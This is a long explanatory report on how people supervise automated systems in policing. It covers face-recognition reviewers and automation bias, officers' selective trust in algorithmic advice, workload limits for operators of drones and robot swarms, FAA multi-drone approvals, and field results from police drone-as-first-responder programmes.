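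Reviewers and software can be more accurate together if neither sees the other's answer first. P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues tested this in 2018 by having forensic examiners rate pairs of faces alone and then averaging each examiner's rating with an algorithm's score. Averaging one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's score was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. Howard and colleagues cite these gains in suggesting that examiners decide independently and a third party combine the results. The method suits forensic laboratories better than street policing, where an officer who receives an alert already knows the algorithm's answer.

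### Advice that fits what an officer already believes

A face match is either right or wrong, but nobody may ever find out whether an algorithm's suggestion about where to send a patrol was good. Officers also usually have their own opinion about where to go. They might follow the suggestion when it matches their opinion and ignore it when it doesn't, which researchers call selective adherence. Unlike automation bias, which spreads the algorithm's errors, selective adherence preserves the officers' own errors and may make them more confident in those errors.

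*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) looked for both problems among 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read up to three scenarios, a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which place police would tend to choose by instinct. In the robbery, it was the one near the highway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, randomly recommended either the instinctive choice or the other place, sometimes with a short explanation.

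Officers rated their trust in the advice on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.25 when the advice matched their instincts. When it contradicted them, the average was 4.73 without an explanation and 4.98 with one. After adjusting for officers who answered several scenarios, the estimated gap between matching and contradictory advice was 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations had no significant effect. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice.

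Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, and that they trust only advice that confirms what they already thought. The result points that way, but "only" is too strong. Officers' trust in advice that contradicted them was still above the middle of the scale, and a gap of 0.38 points in trust would, by itself, change the odds of following the advice by only about 10%. Neither place was the correct answer, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether officers who rejected the advice were right to do so.

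Selten and colleagues built on earlier work by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who gave participants in the Netherlands predictions about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants showed no sign of automation bias, since they did not follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A further experiment with civil servants did not reproduce this pattern. It took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

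If selective adherence carries over to policing, a human check would work worst where the officer and the software share a prejudice. An officer who already thinks a neighbourhood is dangerous would accept an inaccurate forecast about it and might question an accurate forecast about somewhere else. A force could then remove the bias from its software and still get biased decisions, because officers would choose which recommendations to follow.

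### Explanations and the newer police experiments

Vendors and regulators often hope that explanations will help people decide when to trust a system. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public. Over eight rounds, each participant read fictional police notes, chose a crime hotspot on a map, saw a mock AI system's choice and then made a final decision. The system gave no explanation, a written one, a visual one or both.

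No form of explanation helped either group follow the system when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. The retired officers who received both kinds of explanation reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100 compared with 41 for the others, but did not make better decisions. The difference in trust is uncertain because there were only 12 officers, spread across four versions of the system. Explanations showed no effect on trust in the larger public sample, though people found visual and combined explanations more useful than none. Twelve members of the public said they simply followed the system when its explanation was too hard to understand.

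The researchers decided in advance which hotspots counted as right. Over eight rounds, the retired officers chose the right hotspot in four on average, and the public in three. Always following the AI would also have scored four, and always following the police notes would have scored five. Giving a person the final say is supposed to help because the person can weigh the AI's advice against other information, but these participants gained nothing by doing so.

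*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, a chapter by Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), has a title that fairly summarizes the police evidence so far. But the experiments tested short explanations from mock systems. Neither tested a system that could answer an officer's questions about a recommendation, as a current language model could. Its answers might expose weak reasoning, or they might just be more persuasive.

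Experiments with serving officers remain scarce. In August 2026 researchers were still recruiting for *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, a study listed by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Participants will read one of five versions of a deliberately ambiguous counter-terrorism case online. The listed target is at least 120 responses, or about 24 per version. Comparing two groups that small would reliably detect only a large difference, well over twice the size of the trust gap among the Dutch officers, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that none exists.

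### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Most laboratory tests contain far more errors than real work does. White and colleagues put the applicant in half of their lists, but cite an estimate that only one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. The passport officers checked about 60 lists a day, so an officer would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. The researchers also cite a laboratory study of photo ID in which people became worse at spotting mismatches when only 10% of the pairs were mismatched.

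Signal detection theory offers a possible explanation. A reviewer with the average results from the highest band in the 2026 experiment accepts 67% of true matches and 21% of false ones. If nine in ten matches are true, this reviewer is right about 68% of the time. Learning that most matches are true could make the reviewer readier to say "same" without changing their ability to tell faces apart. If their criterion fell from 0.18 to −0.3, they would accept 82% of true matches and 37% of false ones. Overall accuracy would rise to about 80%, but the share of false matches accepted would nearly double.

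This reviewer has improved by the usual measure, overall accuracy. A manager who tracks only accuracy would reward the change, although it defeats the purpose of having a reviewer. Police forces should instead separately measure how many false matches reviewers reject and how many true matches they accept.

The mistakes reviewers tend to make depend on how often their job presents them with a true match. If the person in a shop's footage usually isn't in the police database, most candidate lists contain no true match, and reviewers may get used to rejecting every face and overlook the occasional correct one. At a border, where nearly everyone carries their own passport, reviewers may get used to accepting matches and miss impostors.

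Accurate software can help people catch rare mismatches by flagging them. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes three experiments in which 10% of the face pairs were mismatched and participants saw the output of a real, highly accurate system. They were equally accurate whether they saw its similarity score or only its verdict, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Reviewers find it harder to catch the software's own rare errors, because its long record of being right gives them strong reason to agree with it.

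Fysh and Bindemann cite studies in which people became considerably less accurate on mismatched faces over a single long session. Camera operators in a real-time crime centre must also notice an event before they can judge it, so the face experiments can't be used to estimate how many events they would detect. The half-hour limit on effective attention that Bainbridge cited goes back to experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. A street camera is more interesting to watch than a dial, but an operator may have dozens of feeds and no idea what the next incident will look like.

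### Which remedies work

Choosing people who are good at the task looks like the cheapest remedy. "Super-recognisers" have an unusually strong natural ability to recognise faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven of them got 76% of passport candidate lists right, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for untrained students. On a test with pairs of photographs, the scores were 97%, 90% and 82%. The differences between super-recognisers and examiners could easily be due to chance, but both groups did far better than the students on the passport lists.

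Hahn, Tang and colleagues found in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (2022) that super-recognisers' answers cluster at the confident end of the scale, whereas examiners use the whole scale and agree with one another more often. A detective deciding how much weight to give a match might therefore learn more from an examiner's qualified answer than from a super-recogniser's certain one. A force could use super-recognisers to search for leads and examiners to assess matches that might lead to an arrest.

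The evidence for training is weaker. Examiners receive a lot of training and do well, but they may have been better than average when they started. White and colleagues note that research has found some recommended training methods ineffective. Telling people whether each answer was right seems to improve their accuracy. Police reviewers rarely get such feedback in ordinary work, since many investigations end without anyone establishing who was in the picture. A force would have to use test cases to provide this feedback, which would also let it measure each reviewer's accuracy.

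Hiding the software's verdict removes one source of bias. In the Maryland experiment, volunteers accepted 19% of false matches with no label and 25% with the label "same person". That is a useful gain for a change that is easy to make, but most of the errors remain. Reviewers would also still know that software selected the faces, though shuffling the candidates would at least conceal which one it ranked first. Accurate software does improve people's decisions, so a force probably shouldn't hide its output permanently. Reviewers could record their own judgement first and then see the score.

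A second reviewer should catch some of what the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer accepts 21% of false matches and 67% of true ones, their errors are unrelated, and both must accept a match for it to get through. Then only about 4% of false matches get through, but only 45% of true ones do, so the police lose more than half of their correct leads. In practice, more than 4% of false matches get through, because some people look alike to everyone. Howard and colleagues describe earlier research in which reviewers working in pairs did better than individuals, but fell short of what unrelated errors would predict or were limited by the better member of the pair.

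The second reviewer should also not know the first one's answer. The volunteers in Maryland gave a human's label as much weight as a computer's, so an investigating officer who receives a match marked "confirmed" is likely to lean towards confirming it again. The EU's requirement that two people verify separately is good in this respect.

If a force could make only two changes, the best choices would probably be to test its reviewers and keep the accurate ones, and to have them record a judgement before they see anyone else's. Selecting reviewers has the larger measured effect, and hiding scores will not make a reviewer reliable if they get only one list in five right.

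### What a laboratory task leaves out

Most people in the face experiments had good photographs and plenty of time. Volunteers in the 2026 experiment could take as long as they liked, and most finished all 12 pairs within ten minutes. An officer checking a live facial recognition alert has much less time before the person walks away. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people rely more on the algorithm when they are rushed. Time pressure also makes them worse at spotting mismatches. The laboratory figures therefore probably overstate how well officers check street alerts, and they may understate the performance of a forensic examiner who can spend weeks on a single image.

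The experiments also provide little evidence about how a supervisor's rank affects officers' judgments. The Maryland volunteers were swayed by a label from an anonymous stranger, and a sergeant who has already told the team that they have the right suspect would presumably have more influence. The retired Dutch officers and all the other participants in their experiment were told that an intelligence chief would review their choices, so the experiment cannot show whether this mattered. A useful experiment would give serving officers the same false match with and without a ranking supervisor's endorsement.

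Real consequences could make reviewers either more or less likely to accept a false match. Knowing that an innocent person might be arrested could make them more careful than a student taking part in an experiment for course credit. But a reviewer who rejects a true match may later have to explain why a robber went free, while one who accepts a false match can say that the software suggested it and another officer made the arrest.

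## Experiments on how many machines one operator can supervise

The volunteers in the face-matching experiments judged one pair or one list at a time. An operator in charge of several machines also has to choose which one to look at, and may miss what happens at the others. Most research on this problem involves search robots and military swarms. The problem matters to police because a drone programme that needs one pilot per drone is expensive to expand.

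### Fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one operator can handle before performance falls below a set level. Olsen and Goodrich proposed it in 2003, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner et al., 2023). It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance drops too far, and interaction time, which is how long each intervention takes.

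fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

The top line is the length of one cycle, from the start of one intervention to the start of the next. Dividing it by the interaction time gives the number of interventions that fit into the cycle, and so the number of robots one operator can supervise.

In an invented example, a drone flying to a call needs 5 seconds of the pilot's attention every minute, so its neglect time is 55 seconds and its fan-out is 60/5, or 12. Once the drone is over an incident, it needs 45 seconds a minute, and fan-out drops to 60/45, or about 1.3. The formula assumes that all the robots are alike, so when some drones are travelling and others are on scene, it is easier to add up the seconds of attention each drone needs per minute.

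| Drones in the air | Attention needed per minute |
|---|---|
| Four in transit | 20 seconds |
| One on scene, one in transit | 50 seconds |
| One on scene, three in transit | 60 seconds |
| Two on scene | 90 seconds |
| Four on scene | 180 seconds |

One drone on scene and three in transit take up all of the pilot's time each minute. Two on scene require 50% more time than the pilot has. A rule that lets one pilot fly four drones could therefore allow an easy workload or an impossible one, depending on how many are on scene.

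Fan-out also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If the drone only has to avoid crashing, a modern one can probably fly unattended for minutes, so fan-out can be high. If the pilot must notice when someone draws a gun, the neglect time is a few seconds, and fan-out for the same drone can be very low.

The formula assumes that robots never need the operator at the same time. Suppose four drones each need 15 seconds of attention a minute, which gives a fan-out of four. If their needs arise independently and at random, two or more drones will need the pilot at once about 26% of the time. Some of these needs can wait, since an idle drone can hover, but a fight on the ground continues while the drone waits. The needs are also not independent, because a gust of wind or a failed radio link can affect every drone at once.

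Switching between robots takes time too. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, cites an argument that people perform worse when they switch tasks because information from one task interferes with the other. Alerts and interruptions add to the operator's workload. If a pilot needs five seconds to refocus after each of three glances at drones in transit, the full minute in the table becomes 75 seconds.

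Taranta and colleagues explain that an operator's effort rises in proportion to the number of robots if they work independently, but can rise faster if their actions depend on one another. In their example, two vehicles push the two corners of a box, and the operator has to keep switching between them to hold it straight. Two drones following one suspect around a building would probably need more of this coordination than two drones answering separate calls.

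### Simulated swarms and search robots

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, point out that fan-out varies with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour. They studied changes in the number of robots during a job, which the formula also leaves out. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and participants had to say what colour it had been and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

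The first study had 16 people and between 4 and 20 drones, and the number of drones changed by at most two from one clip to the next. People generally found a given number of drones no harder, and sometimes easier, after a smaller number. After a larger number, it felt as hard or harder, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. The second study had 18 people and up to 24 drones. When the number changed by eight or more, the lingering effect disappeared, but people became less accurate after increases and more accurate after decreases.

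The differences were modest, and spotting a missing dot is little like police work. Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving operators to assign tasks and deal with new problems. But a police pilot's workload is still likely to change abruptly as calls come in, and an average number of drones per pilot would hide those changes.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, ran 16 outdoor missions in which real robots searched for objects such as drills, ropes and mannequins representing survivors. In some missions the robots worked alone, and in others an operator set priorities while the robots acted by themselves most of the time. Teams with an operator found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety incidents, but they were slower to respond to information from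 the robots. In routine conditions, the two kinds of team did about equally well.

The missions copied a competition in which the same group had finished second on a tie-break. In that competition, the operator had to review each object the robots thought they had found before submitting it. Teams in the final could submit only 45 reports for 40 hidden objects, so the operator had to approve detections carefully. The robots' detectors raised too many false alarms for one person to review, so the team added software to the robots that tracked detections and cut the number of reports sent to the operator. Judging what the robots had seen, rather than steering them, limited the operator in this case.

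Robinson and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that a person can often directly control only one robot during a complex task but can manage four to eight semiautonomous ones. Four police drones are at the bottom of that range. Whether the range applies to them depends on how much of the pilot's task the drones have taken over.

### One commander and about a hundred robots

Much higher numbers come from OFFSET, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, developed swarms of small drones and ground robots for urban combat. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's final exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

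The commander wore a virtual reality headset that displayed a model of the town. The commander launched a prepared mission plan in stages and gave group orders, such as to survey a building, rather than steering robots. Software could choose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments. Other team members changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the software that relayed orders.

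Only two people served as commander. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. The researchers collected workload data during 12 shifts. Rain forced four of these into a hotel conference room, where the commanders used only simulated robots. In the main outdoor shifts with a single commander, the team had between 81 and 93 physical robots available, and simulated ones brought the total above 100. ZME Science describes the largest mission as having 110 drones, 30 ground robots and up to 50 additional vehicles, but that mission had two commanders, who divided the area between them.

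To measure workload, the researchers fitted each commander with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these readings to estimate how hard the commander was working on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate their workload, stress and fatigue.

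Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) indicated overload, equivalent to roughly half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams and colleagues write that the commanders crossed the threshold "frequently", which is consistent with the low percentage because the periods of overload were short but occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. The longest lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

Estimates indicated overload more often at some times than the 3% average. On the day that important visitors came to watch, 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes indicated overload, compared with about 5% for the rest of the shift. The commander was trying to keep as many robots moving as possible while sorting out drones that had blocked one another's paths.

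The longest spell of overload came the next day, when the communications network kept failing. The team had restarted the system with only 30 simulated robots, and the commander was trying to issue orders that did not go through. The commander was more overloaded then than when supervising 100 working robots. Bainbridge's point that an industrial plant operator's work piles up when the automation breaks down seems to apply here as well.

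The commanders' own accounts are consistent with this. Both said that choosing individual robots for a task added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose because it would mix real and simulated drones. Launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people in the launch area. The same commander described "flying blind" at another time, when the position data was at least half a minute out of date.

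The 3% figure is approximate. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from the average in a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. An average could hide moments when the display showed too much to take in. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, and the team replaced its bad readings with random values in a plausible range. Stress probably raised some scores, because the algorithm could misclassify a racing heart as physical effort. These errors work in different directions, and it is hard to say which was larger.

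Even a more accurate workload score would not show how many important things the commanders missed, which is what police most need to know. The study also did not compare the commanders with newcomers or with commanders of smaller swarms. The robots had an unusually easy recognition task, because printed tags stood in for hostile fighters, bombs and civilians, and the system turned each tag into an icon on the commander's map. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the connections unreliable. Adams and colleagues expect that adding even a few video feeds would increase the commander's workload, and interpreting live video is a police drone pilot's main task.

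The second OFFSET team reached an even higher ratio at the same event. Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, by giving high-level orders to groups. Both results are good evidence that one person can send many robots around a town. Adams, quoted in The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, calls the research a first step rather than a final solution.

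### The approvals for one police pilot and four drones

Until recently, US police needed a separate pilot for each drone they flew beyond the pilot's sight. In September 2025 the FAA allowed a single pilot at the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department to oversee up to four Skydio drones. It gave a similar approval to a New York electricity utility in January 2026. In March, Skydio announced 12 approvals granted through a new, faster process for multi-drone waivers, to agencies including the police departments of New York City, San Francisco and Oklahoma City and two sheriff's offices. This account comes from *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (Player and Stoltz, 2026). Player and Stoltz handle regulation for Skydio, so they are describing approvals to use their own company's product.

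The number of police agencies that have gained approval since March is harder to determine, because the FAA's public list of waivers gives the agency, place and waived regulation but not the number of drones per pilot. Approved ratios are already higher in private security. Titan Protection (2026), a security firm, announced in February that it had approval for four drones per pilot, and Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* reports that Sunflower Labs received permission for six.

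The FAA's main concern is aviation safety. In *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, Zoldi reports that officials on a panel said they typically limit the ratio to about one pilot to four drones, depending on the automation, the mission and human factors. Applicants must show that adding aircraft does not make a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground more likely. Communication, situational awareness and crew coordination must also hold up as the pilot's workload rises.

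Skydio's safety case depends on software that does most of the flying. The pilot sees all the drones on one map, along with nearby aircraft that broadcast their positions, and has live video from each drone. With one click, the pilot can take manual control of any drone, or make the whole fleet pause, return home, or descend if a low-flying aircraft approaches. The software plans routes around buildings and terrain. A drone returns by itself if its battery runs low or its connection drops, and deploys a parachute if it loses control. The drones typically fly at or below 200 feet or within 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft rarely fly.

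These features are sensible answers to the risk of a crash. For instance, a fleet-wide pause deals with one of the simultaneous emergencies that the fan-out formula leaves out, because the pilot can make every drone safe with a single action. Player and Stoltz say that the features keep the pilot's workload manageable, but they give no measurements. DroneXL notes that the announcement omitted the conditions of each waiver, so it does not show whether an agency must limit how many drones watch incidents at once.

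### Flying four drones and understanding four scenes

Most of Skydio's features reduce the time a pilot spends flying, but they do much less to reduce the time it takes to work out what people on the ground are doing. In the example with invented numbers, better software might cut the attention a drone needs in transit from five seconds a minute to one, while two drones on scene would still need 90 seconds of attention a minute.

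Skydio's two examples for emergency calls avoid this problem. In one, a pilot summons a second drone to replace one whose battery is running low. In the other, a new call arrives as the first is ending, and the pilot sends a second drone while the first flies home. Each case involves only one live scene, apart from a brief overlap, and one pilot can plausibly manage that. Player and Stoltz describe four drones working at the same time, but on inspections and security patrols that follow programmed routes. The summary of a Skydio (2026) webinar also lists "overlapping or simultaneous incidents" among the uses of multi-drone flying, but supervising drones at two armed robberies at once would be a very different job from replacing a drone that is low on battery.

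Officers often need a small detail that is visible only briefly. In Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program*, a caller reports a man waving a gun, and the pilot sees that he is holding a phone. Suppose a pilot has four such scenes and watches each for 15 seconds in turn. If someone shows a weapon for five seconds at a random moment, the pilot has only a one in three chance of watching the right window during any part of that time. Switching every two seconds would raise the chance to almost nine in ten, but the pilot would have at most two seconds to recognise the object and would have to remember which street it was in. Movement glimpsed in another window might help. The pilot can also check recorded video afterwards, but officers may have arrived by then.

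Software could also flag events in the feeds for the pilot. Titan Protection's system filters out routine events, such as animals and moving vegetation, and passes on only incidents involving people or vehicles. This works for a fenced site at night, where anyone present is worth checking. On a city street it would filter out very little, so police software would have to select which people to flag, and the pilot would find its mistakes harder to notice. A pilot who relies on alerts from three unwatched scenes risks automation bias.

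The evidence so far supports letting one pilot move several drones, but it gives no good reason to think that the same person can interpret several emergencies at once. A police force could therefore limit each pilot to one live incident, with their other drones travelling, returning or waiting, and hand any second incident to another pilot. This would reduce the staffing savings that make the approvals attractive, mostly at the busiest times.

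A force that wanted to allow more could test its pilots cheaply by playing them recordings of one, two, three and four incidents at a time, with weapons, injuries and harmless lookalikes appearing at known moments. The pilots would report by radio as they would on a real call. The force would count missed events, false warnings and reports sent to the wrong officers, and time how long each correct warning took. Some trials should include a lost connection or a failing drone, since the OFFSET commander's longest overload came during a fault. It would also be useful to have pilots rate their own workload, but these ratings would be a poor substitute for the other measures, because a pilot who never noticed the gun might rate the workload as low.

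## Field evidence on patrol drones and ground robots

Fernández reports in *Called 911?* that Chula Vista, near San diego, California, began the first drone as first responder (DFR) programme in 2018 and has since flown more than 25,000 missions. Many departments have copied it, and some publish records of every flight. There is now plenty of evidence about what police drone pilots do, but much less about what would have happened without them.

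### The five stages of a drone call

CJTTEC's drone brief divides the work into five stages: triage, deploy, monitor and inform, return, and document.

In most programmes, people handle triage, watching incoming calls and choosing which ones get a drone. Some use Live911, software that lets them hear an emergency call while the caller is still on the line. In Brookhaven, a city of about 60,000 people next to Atlanta, the person listening runs through a mental checklist that includes the type of call, officer safety and whether a drone could gather useful information before officers arrive. If they decide to send a drone, they ask a pilot on a rooftop to launch it. Software that can choose calls by itself, such as Flock Safety's, would take over this assessment.

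A pilot can launch a drone from beside it or remotely from a control room, or the drone can launch automatically, usually after a signal from a sensor such as a gunshot detector. Miami Beach is testing another trigger. When an officer at a traffic stop asks for backup, the officer's body camera broadcasts its position, and Skydio's software can send a drone there and start filming without anyone steering. A person still starts the process, but that officer probably doesn't know the wind conditions at the launch site or whether there is a more urgent call across town.

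Miami Beach's pilots still fly most drone missions by hand, because the city's streets are narrow and the pilots work closely with officers. This should protect them from the loss of manual skill that Bainbridge described. Fernández reports that New York's drones, by contrast, fly themselves to selected priority calls, including ShotSpotter alerts and robberies.

Monitoring the scene and informing officers is the least automated stage. The operator points the camera, decides what matters and describes it over the radio. But software has begun to do some of the monitoring. Flock Safety added number-plate reading to its drones in 2025, according to TechSpot's *First-responder drones are spreading rapidly across the US*, so a drone sent to a fight could also check the cars parked nearby.

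The drone can fly home by itself, but someone usually has to decide that it is no longer needed. Someone also has to judge whether it is fit to fly again, by inspecting it in person or through the cameras and sensors on its dock. Software records the flight path and times, and many departments publish them. Brookhaven also publishes the address and a summary of the incident. Triage is the hardest stage to audit because flight logs do not list the calls that a pilot considered and turned down.

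Older programmes had a second person supervising each drone. *Drone as First Responder Programs* (King, Major and McCollum, 2023), a paper from the research organisation MITRE, describes an operator indoors who flew the drone and worked the camera, while a licensed pilot on the roof watched the sky and had a controller to take over if a helicopter appeared. Departments are now removing the rooftop job. KUOW's *Drones and robbers* reports that the FAA has told police in Redmond, Washington, that they no longer need a human observer.

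### What Dallas pilots decide

Dallas launched its programme on 20 May 2026, with eight docks on the roofs of fire stations. The pilots are experienced police officers who sit in the real-time crime centre. Each must hold an FAA remote pilot certificate and complete a 40-hour course in flying drones in the field. The department interviews applicants and reviews their flight logs. Those it selects take a two-day course on docked drones and then spend several days with an experienced pilot.

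The drones fly from 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. When Police1 described the programme, the pilots had flown 2,083 missions, an average of 27 a day, or about one launch every 22 minutes across the whole unit.

Drone pilots choose which calls to fly to. They fly to nearly every vehicle collision within two miles of a dock and use their experience and intuition to pick the rest. Sergeant Yancy Graves, who directs the programme, says that pilots "don't make decisions. They give information." This is true in the sense that pilots cannot give patrol officers orders, but their choice of calls determines which officers arrive informed and which residents have a police camera overhead.

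Pilots' descriptions also influence what officers do. In the Dallas case of the phone mistaken for a gun, the pilot's report let officers turn off their sirens and approach more slowly. In another case, a caller said he was about to jump from the top floor of a parking garage, and a pilot found him with a thermal camera. Graves says two cars went instead of 15. The pilot may not have decided how many cars to send, but whoever did relied on what the pilot said.

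Other departments acknowledge more openly that drone operators make decisions. Police1 reports that Redmond's chief, Darrell Lowe, considers it essential to use sworn officers as pilots when a drone helps to establish probable cause or cancel a ground response. Chula Vista calls its operator a trained critical incident manager.

Two Californian cases described by King and colleagues show how much can depend on a drone operator's description. In 2019 a caller in Chula Vista reported a man waving a handgun outside a taco shop. The drone operator told officers that the man was acting strangely and seemed to be talking to himself, then saw him light a cigarette with the "gun". The officers approached without drawing their weapons. In Santa Monica, a drone filmed a teenager pulling what looked like a handgun from a pocket. The video later revealed a gas cartridge, which suggested a BB gun. Officers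 who arrived in between would have had apparent confirmation of a real gun.

Departments and drone companies prefer to tell stories in which the drone calmed things down. But pilots can presumably also give officers false reassurance, since a camera a few hundred feet up can miss a gun under a jacket. A tired pilot might say "He has nothing in his hands" when the accurate report is "I can't see anything in his hands." A department could measure the error rate by comparing recordings of what pilots said with what officers found.

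Graves's distinction could also affect who takes the blame. If pilots only give information, an officer who acts on a wrong description is responsible for the result, despite having had little time to check it. Dallas pilots can send officers a link to the live video, but an officer driving to an emergency can hardly study it. The officer on the street may therefore be closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than the pilot is.

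### How often drones arrive first and replace a patrol visit

The police department in Montgomery County, Maryland, publishes the most detailed results. Its *2024 MCPD Annual Report on Crime & Safety* (2025) reports that drones responded to 1,667 calls. They arrived first at 1,292 of them, and their operators cleared 271 calls before patrol officers got there.

Figures for the other two departments are less complete. Brookhaven's arrival figures appear in Police1's *DFR in action*, and its figure for cleared calls comes from *How Brookhaven PD achieved a 77% shoplifting clearance rate*, a marketing page by Axon, which sells the department equipment. In June 2025 the Redmond Police Department reported the share of drone responses that cancelled patrol units. Redmond's arrival figure comes from a Washington Post article summarised in Newsmax's *Drones as First Responders Draw Praise, Worry*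 (2025).

| Department | Calls with a drone | Drone arrived first | Cleared without patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery County, 2024 | 1,667 | 77.5% | 16% |
| Brookhaven, 2024 | Over 1,700 | 72% | 10% (Axon's figure, period unclear) |
| Redmond, to June 2025 | 813 | About 75% | 19% |

Elsewhere the share of cleared calls is similar or a little higher. Fenley's *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit* reports about 20% for Fresno, and King and colleagues report 21% for Elizabeth, New Jersey, and about 25% for Chula Vista.

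None of these percentages measures the drone's effect, mainly because pilots select the calls. Suppose 10% of calls in a district turn out to need no officer. A pilot who is good at spotting them from the dispatcher's notes might clear 30% of the calls they fly to, while a pilot who chose at random would clear 10%. Pilots can also raise the share of calls where the drone arrives first by choosing calls near the dock. Montgomery County also excludes crimes that happened earlier if no suspect is there and nobody is in danger.

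Some cleared calls would also have ended without a drone. *St. Louis Police Drone Responds to First 911 Call* (STL.News, 2026) describes the city's first DFR mission, flown in November 2026 after a resident reported a man knocking on doors and moving through alleys. The drone found nobody, a dispatcher confirmed with the caller that the man had gone, and police cancelled the officers. The dispatcher's call might have been enough without the drone. Similarly, a Chula Vista operator who saw no sign of a reported fight phoned the shop, and the clerk said the men had left.

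Redmond's 19% is the share of drone responses that cancelled a patrol unit. Like the other percentages here, it does not measure the drones' effect. The neighbouring City of Bellevue's announcement of its own programme, *Bellevue expands unmanned aerial systems use*, says that Redmond "saw an 18.8% drop in officer-initiated responses in 2025". This is probably the same kind of figure, restated as a reduction in police work. *Eyes in the Sky, Decisions on the Ground*, a press release carried by Police1, says Redmond cancelled patrol on roughly a quarter of 659 drone calls in 2024. That figure and the 19% cover different periods, so both could be right.

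Montgomery County reports an average arrival time of 50 seconds when the drone arrived first, but does not say what starting point it used. A later study of the same programme found a median arrival time of 4.6 minutes after the call. The 50 seconds were probably counted from launch or shortly before it, which would leave out part of the caller's wait.

The percentages also don't measure how many calls the operators were wrong to clear. An operator can use a drone to confirm that a broken-down car is no longer on the road, but not to see an injured person behind a closed door. Departments could look for such errors by checking how often someone calls again from the same address later that day.

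### Whether drones save staff time

Montgomery County says drones returned 491 officers to service in 2024. If each return saved an hour, which seems generous for a cancelled visit, the total would be about a quarter of one full-time officer's working year. The 271 cleared calls were about one in 770 of the calls to which the county sent officers. The programme itself needed trained operators, and a contractor supplied staff for the rooftops.

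The savings from cleared calls alone fall far short of the programme's cost, but this calculation leaves out many of the drones' possible benefits. They helped to locate or stop 526 people that year, and finding a suspect from the air may save several officers an hour of searching. The programme also grew to 2,123 flights in 2025.

Cincinnati moved officers from patrol to fly its drones, and some colleagues were sceptical at first, according to Police1's *The hidden return on DFR*. A police official there said drones had removed the need to send a field officer 21% of the time, and called this the biggest return. To find the net saving, the department would have to subtract the hours its pilots no longer spend on patrol.

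Docks may save more money than clearing calls by drone does. King and colleagues reported in 2023 that Chula Vista was paying about $400,000 a year for pilots at four launch sites. Montgomery County planned to move to docks in 2026 and expected much lower costs and longer hours, according to its *2025 Annual Report on Crime and Safety*. If most of the savings come from docks, the technology will have reduced staffing mainly by removing a person who supervised the drone.

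### Two attempts at a fair comparison

Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina who spent 20 years as a police officer in Salt Lake City, has studied Montgomery County's drone programme. The university's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* calls the study the world's first randomised controlled trial of drones as first responders. The trial's first phase ran from December 2025 to April 2026 and covered 652 drone deployments.

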